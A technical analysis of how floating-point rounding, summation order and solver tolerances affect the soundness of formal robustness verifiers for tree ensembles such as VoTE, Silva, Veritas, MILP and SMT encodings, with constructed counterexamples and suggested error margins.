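Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that VoRF represents real values as 32-bit floating-point numbers so that its errors are the same as scikit-learn's. But scikit-learn uses float32 only for the features. In version 1.7.2, its random forests keep their totals in float64, and Debian's copy of *_tree.pxd*, one of the library's source files, declares leaf values as float64. Version 0.18, which is older than VoRF, already used both formats, and Debian's copy of its *_tree.pyx* defines a type for each.

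If VoRF did add in float32, its results could differ slightly from scikit-learn's. For a forest of 25 trees, the largest in the VoRF experiments, rounding the leaf values to float32, adding them and dividing can change an average probability by at most about 0.0000016. A verdict could therefore be wrong only if two classes' average probabilities are within about 0.000003 of each other.

By 2021, VoTE stored leaf values in 64 bits, according to *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021). The paper compares VoTE with Silva, another tree verifier, which stores leaf values as 32-bit integers and converts them to 64-bit floating-point numbers during the analysis. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added the same conversion to VoTE's input so that both tools had the same model. They also converted each model to VoTE's format and back, and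 found no discrepancies. Whenever the two verifiers solved the same number of images, they reported the same number as robust. This is good evidence that the tools agree, but it does not test either against the program that runs the model.

The 2021 paper defines trees and their outputs over the rational numbers, so its argument that VoTE is sound and complete concerns exact arithmetic. Whether VoTE is sound and complete for a deployed model depends on whether its arithmetic matches the library's, and it has to be matched to each library separately. Törnblom's README for VoTE lists XGBoost and CatBoost among the packages needed for the tool's tests, but it doesn't specify a number format. XGBoost adds leaf values in float32, so a verifier that adds them in float64 doesn't reproduce its arithmetic.

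### A constructed false certificate

This invented ensemble has four trees and one input x, and it outputs "yes" if the sum of the leaf values is positive. The first tree always returns 2^24, the third −2^24 and the fourth −0.5. The second returns 1 if x ≤ 0.5 and 3 otherwise. The table gives the running total after each tree when a program adds the leaf values from left to right.

| Leaf value added | x ≤ 0.5, real | x ≤ 0.5, float32 | x > 0.5, real | x > 0.5, float32 |
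|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 or 3 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,219 | 16,777,220 |
| −2^24 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In float32, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and 2^24 + 3 rounds to 2^24 + 4. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic computes sums of 0.5 and 2.5 and certifies that the answer is always "yes", but the deployed program answers "no" for every x up to 0.5.

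Adding in float64 gives the correct sums, so a float64 verifier would issue the same false certificate for a float32 program. A verifier that adds in float32, in the same order as the program, gets −0.5 and rejects the property.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack of this kind on a tree verifier, possibly only because few people have tried. An attacker who supplies the model could build an ensemble like this one in minutes, but hiding it would be much harder than hiding a malicious network. Zombori and colleagues spread a huge number over the layers of a network, whereas an ensemble has no layers and only adds leaf values. If no leaf value exceeds 0.1, the total cannot reach 2^24 with fewer than about 168 million trees. Checking the largest leaf value in the file is therefore enough to detect the attack.

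Large leaf values can also be legitimate, for instance in a model that predicts prices in the tens of millions. A rounding error of 1 would be tiny compared with such a prediction, but it could still make a certificate wrong if the certificate states that the prediction never exceeds an exact limit.

### The error in an ordinary ensemble

Leaf values in a boosted classifier are usually small. For 500 trees with leaf values of at most 0.1 in absolute value, the absolute values add up to at most 50. Jeannerod and Rump's bound then limits the float32 error to

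499 · 2^-24 · 50 ≈ 0.0015,

whatever the order of addition. In float64 the limit is about 3 × 10^-12.

A verifier can use this number as a safety margin. If the model classifies by the sign of one sum, the verifier certifies a region only when the smallest real-arithmetic sum in it is above 0.0015. If the model computes a separate sum for each class, the difference between sums must exceed twice that, 0.003. If the program also rounds each leaf value to float32 before adding, the factor 499 becomes 500.

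Few regions should lose their certificates. If the smallest sums for 10,000 regions were spread evenly between −5 and 5, only one or two would fall between 0 and 0.0015 and lose their certificates.

Actual errors are likely to be much smaller than the bound. ONNX's *Convert a pipeline with a LightGBM regressor* tests a LightGBM model with 1,000 trees, whose leaf values LightGBM adds in float64. Converting the model to add them in float32 changed the predictions for 1,000 rows by at most 0.0000024. For 1,000 leaf values of up to 0.1, the bound would be about 0.006. The leaf values in the test were probably mostly well below 0.1, and many of the rounding errors must have cancelled.

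The converter can reduce the error further by splitting the ensemble into groups, adding in float32 within each group and in float64 between groups. The largest difference was 0.0000013 with groups of 500 trees, 0.00000043 with groups of 100, and 0.00000016 with groups of 20. Prediction took about 13% longer with groups of 100. A verifier has to account for this option because it changes both the number format and the grouping of the sum.

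### What finitely many outputs guarantee

An ensemble's margins have a smallest positive value, so Jia and Rinard's continuity argument does not apply to it. If this value is larger than the possible rounding error, every correct certificate for the real-arithmetic model also holds for the deployed one, as long as the inputs reach the same leaves in both models.

This is easy to establish for some forests. If a forest has 100 trees and every leaf probability is a whole number of hundredths, the average probabilities are multiples of 0.0001, so two classes either tie exactly or differ by at least 0.0001. The float64 error in an average is only about 10^-14, so rounding can affect the answer only when classes tie exactly.

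This guarantee does not hold for boosted trees, because their leaf values can be almost any floating-point numbers. An ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32^100, or about 10^150, combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because the trees test the same features, but the rest can still produce sums extremely close to zero. Finding the smallest positive sum over the whole input space would usually be impractical, because verifying robustness is NP-complete even for a single region, as Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*.

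A verifier doesn't need that number, because it only has to compare the smallest sum in the region it is checking with the error bound for that region. An attacker who wants a false certificate has to find a region where the sum is small enough.

### Bounds from each tree's extreme leaves

A verifier can also bound the deployed sum without an error formula. It takes the smallest leaf value that each tree can return in the region and adds these values exactly as the program would:

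lower bound = round(… round(round(min_1 + min_2) + min_3) … + min_M).

Rounding is monotone, so no input in the region can give the program a lower total than the smallest leaf values do. The largest leaf values give an upper bound in the same way. For the four trees in the constructed example, the bounds are −0.5 and 3.5, which are the two outputs of the float32 program.

These bounds work with ordinary rounding to nearest, so the verifier avoids the rounding-mode switches that slowed down PyRAT's CPU version. They can be loose because the trees' smallest leaves may require contradictory inputs, such as x ≤ 0 and x > 5. VoTE handles this by splitting the box, which replaces one tree's bounds with actual leaf values. Its intermediate bounds are safe for the deployed program if it adds the known leaf values first and then the remaining trees' extremes one at a time, in the program's order.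 Adding up the remaining trees separately as a subtotal would change the rounding.

If a program computes one sum per class, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound for each class's sum. It certifies the region if the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. In real arithmetic, the verifier could get tighter results by subtracting another class's values from the predicted class's tree by tree and bounding the difference. But the program never computes that difference, so the verifier would have to add the safety margin of 2E.

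Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles for which the bounds are exact. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must be more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change an attacker can make to a feature. An attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. When distance is measured as the largest change to any feature, a single attack can send every tree to its worst leaf. Adding these leaves' values in the program's order gives the deployed program's exact worst score, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

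Their verifier, CARVE-GBM, uses a different formula. It computes the score s at the original input and subtracts Γ, the sum of the most the attacker can gain in each tree. In real arithmetic s − Γ is the worst score, but in floating-point arithmetic it may not be, even for a single tree. Suppose the original leaf value is 2^24, the attacker can reach a leaf with −0.5, and a score of at least 0 means "yes". The gain is 2^24 + 0.5, which float32 rounds to 2^24, so s − Γ is 0 and a float32 implementation would certify "yes". But the program returns −0.5, which means "no". This example is also constructed, and it works in float64 with 2^53 in place of 2^24.

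Calzavara and colleagues also describe a slower version that builds the worst input and runs the model on it. Running the model uses the program's own arithmetic, but the input is computed by addition and could round to the wrong side of a threshold. Adding the worst leaf values directly is faster and avoids rounding the input.

### Votes and integers

Some ensembles use a majority vote instead of adding scores: each tree predicts a class, and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. The totals are whole numbers no larger than the number of trees. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, so adding the votes in any order gives the exact count for up to about 16.8 million trees. The verifier then only has to apply the program's rule for breaking ties.

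Scikit-learn's random forests average probabilities rather than count votes, but by default the effect is nearly the same. Unless the user sets a limit, each tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains training examples of only one class. Each leaf then gives that class a probability of 1 and the others 0, so adding the probabilities is the same as counting votes. The final division divides every class's count by the same number, so it cannot change the winner. Rounding in the sum is therefore harmless for such forests, and a certificate proved in real arithmetic also holds for the deployed program if the inputs and thresholds match.

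This stops being true when a user limits the depth, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did, or when identical training rows have different labels. The leaves then contain fractions such as 1/3, which floating-point arithmetic must round.

Developers can also replace fractional leaf values with integers. In *InTreeger*, Bart, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2025) present a tool that trains a tree model and generates integer-only C code for it. They report no loss of precision. As with fixed-point numbers, only overflow can make the sum wrong, and a verifier can rule that out by adding up the largest leaf values. The verifier then has to use the integers in the generated code rather than the original fractions.

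### The order in which libraries add trees

Copying a program's arithmetic requires knowing the order in which it adds the trees' outputs. In scikit-learn, this order depends on the n_jobs setting, which is unrelated to the trained model. By default, one thread processes the trees in sequence. With several threads, each thread adds a tree's probabilities to a shared total as soon as it finishes that tree. A lock prevents simultaneous writes but does not control which thread goes first, so the order can change from run to run.

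Even three trees are enough for this to change an answer. In another constructed example, a forest sorts inputs into ten classes, and for some box of inputs the trees give classes A and B these probabilities:

| Class | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum, trees 1, 2, 3 | Sum, trees 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 |

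The other eight classes share the remaining probability equally, so each is far below A and B. The model predicts A if the trees finish in order, but B if they finish in reverse order. VoTE takes the trees in the order in which they appear in the model file, so it would certify A, and the certificate would be false for a run in which the trees finished in reverse.

In real arithmetic A and B are tied here. With 100 trees, float64 errors in a forest's averages can change the prediction only when the top classes are tied or separated by less than roughly 10^-14. A verifier can account for all possible orders of addition by refusing to certify regions with such small margins. Alternatively, the user can run the forest with one thread, which fixes the order.

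In *cpu predictor*, an older version of XGBoost's CPU prediction code, each thread instead works on separate blocks of rows. For each row, a loop goes through the trees in order and adds each leaf value to a float32 total, so the number of threads does not affect the order of addition for any row. A verifier that follows the same loop from the same starting score would reproduce the result.

GPU results may differ slightly from CPU results, and XGBoost's developers do not require them to match exactly. One of their tests, reproduced in Rust Digger's *test gpu predictor*, accepts differences of up to 0.001 between CPU and GPU predictions. Another XGBoost test allows a relative difference of 10^-6, which is 8 to 17 float32 steps. A bit-for-bit match on the CPU should therefore not be taken to guarantee one on the GPU, although these tolerances do not establish that the GPU adds leaf values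 in a different order.

XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that results can differ slightly between runs because of summation order and multi-threading, without distinguishing training from prediction. The distinction matters for verification because a change in order during prediction can make the certified model give different results, whereas a change during training only produces a slightly different model before the verifier certifies it.

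According to a reply to a LightGBM issue raised by deltamacht, GPU results can depend on the order in which threads finish. That discussion is about training and doesn't establish whether the order is fixed when LightGBM makes predictions. Since LightGBM adds in float64, even an error margin covering every order of addition would be tiny.

Compiling the ensemble can make the order of addition explicit. An older example in Treelite's *Specifying models using model builder* shows the C code Treelite generates from a set of trees. The code starts with a float32 total of zero, converts each leaf value to float32 and adds the values one tree at a time. A verifier can take the format, constants and order directly from this code, provided it is compiled without options that let the compiler reorder floating-point sums.

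Developers who write their own prediction code in Python can lose this control if they collect the leaf values in an array and call NumPy's sum function. Xie and colleagues found that NumPy keeps eight running totals even for short lists. NumPy also splits long arrays into chunks of 8,192 numbers, which *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) traces to a buffer whose size users can change with a NumPy setting. An ensemble with fewer than 8,192 trees fits into one chunk, but NumPy still does not add its leaf values from left to right.

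## Tree verifiers that rely on optimisation and logic solvers

VoTE can reproduce a deployed ensemble's output bit for bit because it adds the leaf values itself, in an order its developers choose. Many other tree verifiers leave the sum to a general-purpose solver, or add the leaf values in an order convenient for the search algorithm. Their guarantees then depend on the solver's arithmetic, which ranges from floating point with tolerances to exact fractions.

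### Encoding trees for a mixed-integer solver

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how to express a tree ensemble as an MILP problem. The problem is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the ensemble's classification. If that change has size r, the ensemble is robust at that input for every radius below r.

Each distinct threshold test x < τ gets a binary variable p, which is 1 if the test succeeds. Each leaf gets a variable l between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Four kinds of constraint make these variables behave like trees:

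- If a feature has thresholds τ_1 < τ_2 < … < τ_K, then p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_K, because an input below one threshold is also below every higher one.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At the root of a tree, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "true" side.
- At every other node, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p.

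If every p is exactly 0 or 1, one leaf per tree has l = 1 and the others have l = 0. The leaf variables therefore don't need to be integer variables, which leaves the solver fewer variables to branch on. For an input with a negative score, one more constraint requires the answer to change:

v_1·l_1 + v_2·l_2 + … ≥ 0,

where v_1, v_2, … are the leaf values of all the trees.

The feature values do not appear in these constraints, and the thresholds only determine the order of the p variables and how much each one adds to the distance. The solver therefore never compares a feature with a threshold, but it must keep every p at 0 or 1.

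### A tolerance multiplied by a leaf value

Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, which by default accepts an integer variable up to 10^-5 away from a whole number. This tolerance can matter in a constructed example where a single tree returns 1,000,000 if x < 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and the answer is "yes" if the result is at least 0.

At x = 0.9 the deployed tree returns −1, so the answer is "no". The comparison is exact, and x has to fall by more than 0.4 before the answer changes. But the solver may set p to 0.00001, which counts as 0. The two leaf variables are then 0.00001 and 0.99999, and the sum is

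1,000,000·0.00001 − 1·0.99999 = 9.00001.

The sum is now positive, although the test still counts as failed. Crossing the threshold requires moving a distance of 0.4, but the solver counts only a fraction 0.00001 of that distance, so it can report that a change of 0.000004 is enough.

With ordinary leaf values the leak is much smaller. In a tree of depth d, each of the d nodes on the path can pass up to 10^-5 to the wrong leaves. For 1,000 trees of depth 4 with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, the total error is at most

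1,000·4·10^-5·0.2 = 0.008,

ignoring the smaller tolerance on the constraints. The bound on float32 rounding for such an ensemble is about 0.006, so the solver's tolerance can matter as much as the program's rounding. One of the models that Kantchelian and colleagues tested had 1,000 trees of depth 4, though they do not give its leaf values.

As with networks, loose constraints mostly cause false counterexamples, so the reported distance tends to be too small. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the extreme case by letting every p take any value from 0 to 1. This reduced the average distance on a breast cancer model from 0.210 to 0.064.

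A reported distance can also be too large for reasons unrelated to rounding. In the example, the test x < 0.5 is strict, so a change of exactly 0.4 is not enough, but any larger change is. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this with a guard value of 10^-4, about the size of the solver's tolerance. Their printed formula subtracts this value, giving a safe distance of 0.3999. A program that added it would report 0.4001, and a certificate for that radius would be false, because x = 0.49999 is only 0.40001 away.

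Stopping the solver early has a similar effect. For a model that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, Gurobi was still searching after a day, so they reported the best solution it found in an hour. The distance from the original input to that solution is only an upper bound on the robust radius, so it does not certify robustness at any radius.

Even with an exact MILP solver, the certificates would apply only to the real-arithmetic sum. To cover the deployed program, the last constraint should require a sum of at least −E instead of 0, where E is the bound on the rounding error of the leaf sum. If the modified problem has no solution, the program's computed sum is negative throughout the region.

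### Exact fractions in logic solvers

SMT solvers such as Z3 can decide formulas about real numbers exactly. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) represents the output of each tree i as a real variable W_i and the ensemble's output as F = W_1 + … + W_M. In their example, the first tree returns 1 if A_1 < 5 and 2 otherwise. The second returns 5 if A_2 is false. If A_2 is true, it returns 3 when A_1 < 3 and 4 otherwise.

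Suppose a user asks whether F can exceed 5 when A_1 < 2. The solver finds that F can, because A_2 = false gives 1 + 5 = 6. If the user instead asks whether F can exceed 6, the solver proves that it cannot. The solver needs no guard value because it handles strict inequalities directly.

Such a proof is exact for the sum in real arithmetic but does not cover the floating-point sum that the deployed ensemble computes. An SMT solver would falsely certify the four-tree ensemble constructed in the previous section.

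Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used Z3 to check models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Under one rule, a model must never predict this where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, so its score there must be at most 0. The most heavily constrained model satisfied the other three rules but narrowly violated this one. Running the deployed model on the solver's counterexample would show whether the violation still occurs with rounding. A proof that the score never exceeds 0 can't be checked this way, and since the exact score may equal 0 somewhere, rounding could push the deployed model's score above 0. A proof that the score never exceeds −E, where E bounds the rounding error, would cover the deployed model.

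Another of Kumar's rules is that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk, and an XGBoost model trained with a matching constraint satisfied it. Rounding is monotone, so it cannot break this rule if the constraint holds for each tree separately and the program adds the trees' outputs in a fixed order. Proving the rule only for the real-arithmetic total is not enough. Suppose one tree always returns 2^24, and stronger shaking raises the second tree's output from 0 to 1 and lowers the third's from 0 to −0.75. The real-arithmetic sum rises by 0.25, but in float32 the 1 is lost to rounding and the computed sum falls from 16,777,216 to 16,777,215.

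Exact arithmetic can be slow. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Gurobi and Z3 the same questions in a search for "glitches", places where a small increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. On the four models for which both solvers finished, each found glitches in 18 of the 32 features and their counts matched on every model, so Gurobi's tolerances evidently made little difference. But on one of those four models, Gurobi took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149. On ten of the eleven other models in the study, Z3 did not answer any question within its 5,000-second limit.

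An SMT solver could also reproduce the deployed sum by modelling each floating-point addition, and a tree ensemble has far fewer additions than a network. However, the SMT encodings of Devos, Kumar and Chandra all use real arithmetic.

### Adding leaf values over overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues turn verification into a graph problem. Each leaf that an input in the region can reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. Some input therefore reaches every leaf in a set that has one leaf per tree, all joined to one another. The verifier has to find the largest total among these combinations, or an upper bound on it.

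To get a bound quickly, the method divides the trees into small groups. Within each group, it lists the overlapping combinations of leaves and adds up the leaf values in each combination. It then adds the largest total from each group, even if no single input can produce all of those totals. Merging groups makes the bound tighter. On a model trained on the HIGGS particle physics data, the method took 1.29 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for MILP, and certified 79% of the exact radius on average.

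Libraries usually add one tree at a time, so the grouping can change the rounding. Suppose four trees return −2^24, −1, −1 and 2^24, and the ensemble answers "yes" if the sum is at least 0. In float32,

one tree at a time: ((−2^24 − 1) − 1) + 2^24 = 0
in groups of two: (−2^24 − 1) + (−1 + 2^24) = −1.

The real-arithmetic sum is −2. The verifier would certify "no", and the deployed program would answer "yes".

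Chen and colleagues do not specify a number format for these sums. If the verifier also rounds, its bound must be below zero by at least the program's maximum error plus the verifier's own, which would be negligible in float64. For multiclass models, the method negates the competing class's leaf values and adds both classes' trees together. The program never computes this combined sum, so the margin below zero must cover the program's rounding errors in both classes' scores.

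The bound is often loose, which leaves some room for rounding errors, as it did for CROWN. But users can't rely on this, because on the ordinary MNIST model the method's average radius agreed with the exact average radius to two digits.

Chen and colleagues define trees with tests of the form x ≤ η, but they trained their models with XGBoost, which tests x < t. The two rules differ only when an input equals the threshold. Setting η to the largest float32 number below t makes them agree for all float32 inputs.

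Veritas, the verifier that Devos and colleagues presented in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, searches for the highest output by choosing one leaf per tree, in order. For each partial choice it computes

g + h,

where g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, the verifier takes the largest leaf value whose box overlaps the current one, and h is the sum of these. It always extends the choice with the highest g + h. In real arithmetic this number is never below the best total that the choice can lead to, so the first complete choice to reach the top of the list is optimal.

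The sum g follows the order of the trees, but adding h as a separate subtotal breaks that order. Suppose the first leaf has the value 0.1 and the other two trees can contribute at most 0.2 and 0.3. In float64, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds the same values from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, which is above the supposed upper bound. Veritas could therefore stop at a total slightly below the highest one the program can produce. Adding the remaining values to g one at a time, in the program's order and format, would prevent this.

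Neither Devos and colleagues' description of the search nor the Veritas README, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles with VERITAS*, specifies a number format. In the README's example, Veritas converts a scikit-learn forest of three trees into a sum of the trees' probabilities with a starting score of −1.5. This sum is positive exactly when the average probability is above 0.5. Scikit-learn averages each class's probabilities and picks the class with the larger average. The two rules agree in real arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree when the classes are almost tied.

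The converted trees also use tests of the form x < t, whereas scikit-learn uses x ≤ t. The conversion preserves every path only if it raises each threshold to the next float32 number. The README gives thresholds to about six digits, too few to tell whether Veritas does this.

Developers can test such conversions automatically. Code hosted by Frama-C for the verification platform CAISAR computes an XGBoost model's leaf sum in two ways and prints an error unless the results are exactly equal. CAISAR computes both sums itself with 64-bit numbers, so the test cannot detect a difference from XGBoost's float32 sum.

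### Intervals of scores in Silva

Abstract interpretation, a standard technique for analysing programs, runs a calculation on descriptions of whole sets of inputs. Ranzato and Zanella's verifier Silva, presented in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2020), applies it to tree ensembles. For each box of inputs, Silva computes an interval for every class's score. It rules out any class whose upper bound is below another class's lower bound. For example, if the intervals are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third classes remain. If the intervals are inconclusive, Silva splits the box along the next tree's leaves.

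Ranzato and Zanella prove that this method is sound and complete. Their soundness proof requires the interval sum and the division by the number of trees to contain the exact results. They do not discuss rounding, although Silva is written in C and adds 64-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding the intervals outwards, which Murray calls an established remedy, would meet the requirement for the real-arithmetic model. Using the program's format, formula and order of addition would also be enough for the deployed model, because Szász and colleagues proved that intervals computed in the same order contain the program's sum.

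The certified model and the program can also differ on exact ties. Silva's model returns every class with the highest score, so it counts a tie as a change of output. Ranzato and Zanella's main example is an image of a 7 that Silva altered until the classes 2 and 7 tied. Scikit-learn returns only the first tied class in its list, so with an exact tie it would return 2 and the attack would work. If 7 had tied with 9, it would still have returned 7. Counting ties as failures is cautious, but a resulting counterexample may not change the deployed model's output.

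Ranzato and Zanella found that the robustness figures from Silva and VoTE differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, but could not explain why. They had trained a separate model for each tool. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later ran both tools on the same models and found that the results agreed, so the gap probably came from the training, not the arithmetic.

### Scaling leaf values to whole numbers

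Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) avoid fractions altogether in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Their tool, SensPB, checks whether changing only certain features can turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no". In their experiments, the probability of "yes" must be at least 0.65 for a confident "yes" and at most 0.35 for a confident "no". The corresponding sums of leaf values are at least δ and at most −δ, where δ = log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.619.

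SensPB multiplies every leaf value by α and rounds the result to a whole number. It rounds up for the input that should get "yes" and down for the one that should get "no", so rounding can only make a counterexample easier to find. With α = 1,000, a leaf value of 0.0537 becomes 54 for the first input and 53 for the second, and the thresholds become 619 and −619. Z3 then solves a problem with only whole numbers and yes-or-no variables, so it needs no tolerance.

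If Z3 finds no solution, the real-arithmetic model has no such pair of inputs, but a pair that Z3 does find may fall slightly short of the target sums. Ahmad and colleagues prove that each sum misses its target by at most (M + 1)/α for M trees. They set α to 10M, so for 100 trees the shortfall is at most about 0.1. The "yes" probability could then be about 0.63 instead of 0.65.

The rounding also gives the certificates a safety margin, which Ahmad and colleagues do not mention. A whole number that fails to reach 619 is at most 618. For any pair of inputs, at least one real-arithmetic sum therefore misses its target by at least 1/α, which is 0.001 for 100 trees. If no leaf value exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, float32 rounding can change the sum by at most about 0.00006, so the certificate also holds for the deployed sum. With their choice of α and leaf values of this size, the margin is large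 enough for up to 256 trees, and their largest ensemble had 200. XGBoost rounds again when it converts the sum to a probability, but that error is far smaller than the remaining margin.

The method was also faster than SMT with real arithmetic, which Ahmad and colleagues implemented for comparison. On one model with 80 trees, SensPB took 8.3 seconds on average and the SMT version took 106. On most of the larger models, the SMT version did not finish within an hour.

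The table assumes that each verifier treats inputs and thresholds the same way the deployed program does. E is the bound on the program's rounding error in one score. The allowance is 2E when a certificate compares two scores.

| Method | Arithmetic | What it certifies | What would make it sound for the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP with Gurobi | Floating point with tolerances | The real-arithmetic sum, barring solver errors | An exact solver and an allowance of E |
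| SMT with Z3 | Exact fractions | The real-arithmetic sum | An allowance of E, or constraints that reproduce each rounded addition |
| Chen and colleagues' graph method | Format not stated; adds trees in groups | The real-arithmetic sum, barring the verifier's own rounding | Allowances for the program's rounding and the verifier's |
| Veritas | Format not stated; adds the remaining trees as a subtotal | The real-arithmetic sum, barring the verifier's own rounding | The program's format and order for every bound, or the same two allowances |
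| Silva | 64-bit floating point | The real-arithmetic score, barring the verifier's own rounding | The program's format, order and formula, or outward rounding and an allowance of E |
| SensPB | Whole numbers after scaling by α | The real-arithmetic sum, with a margin of at least 1/α | A value of α small enough that 1/α exceeds E |
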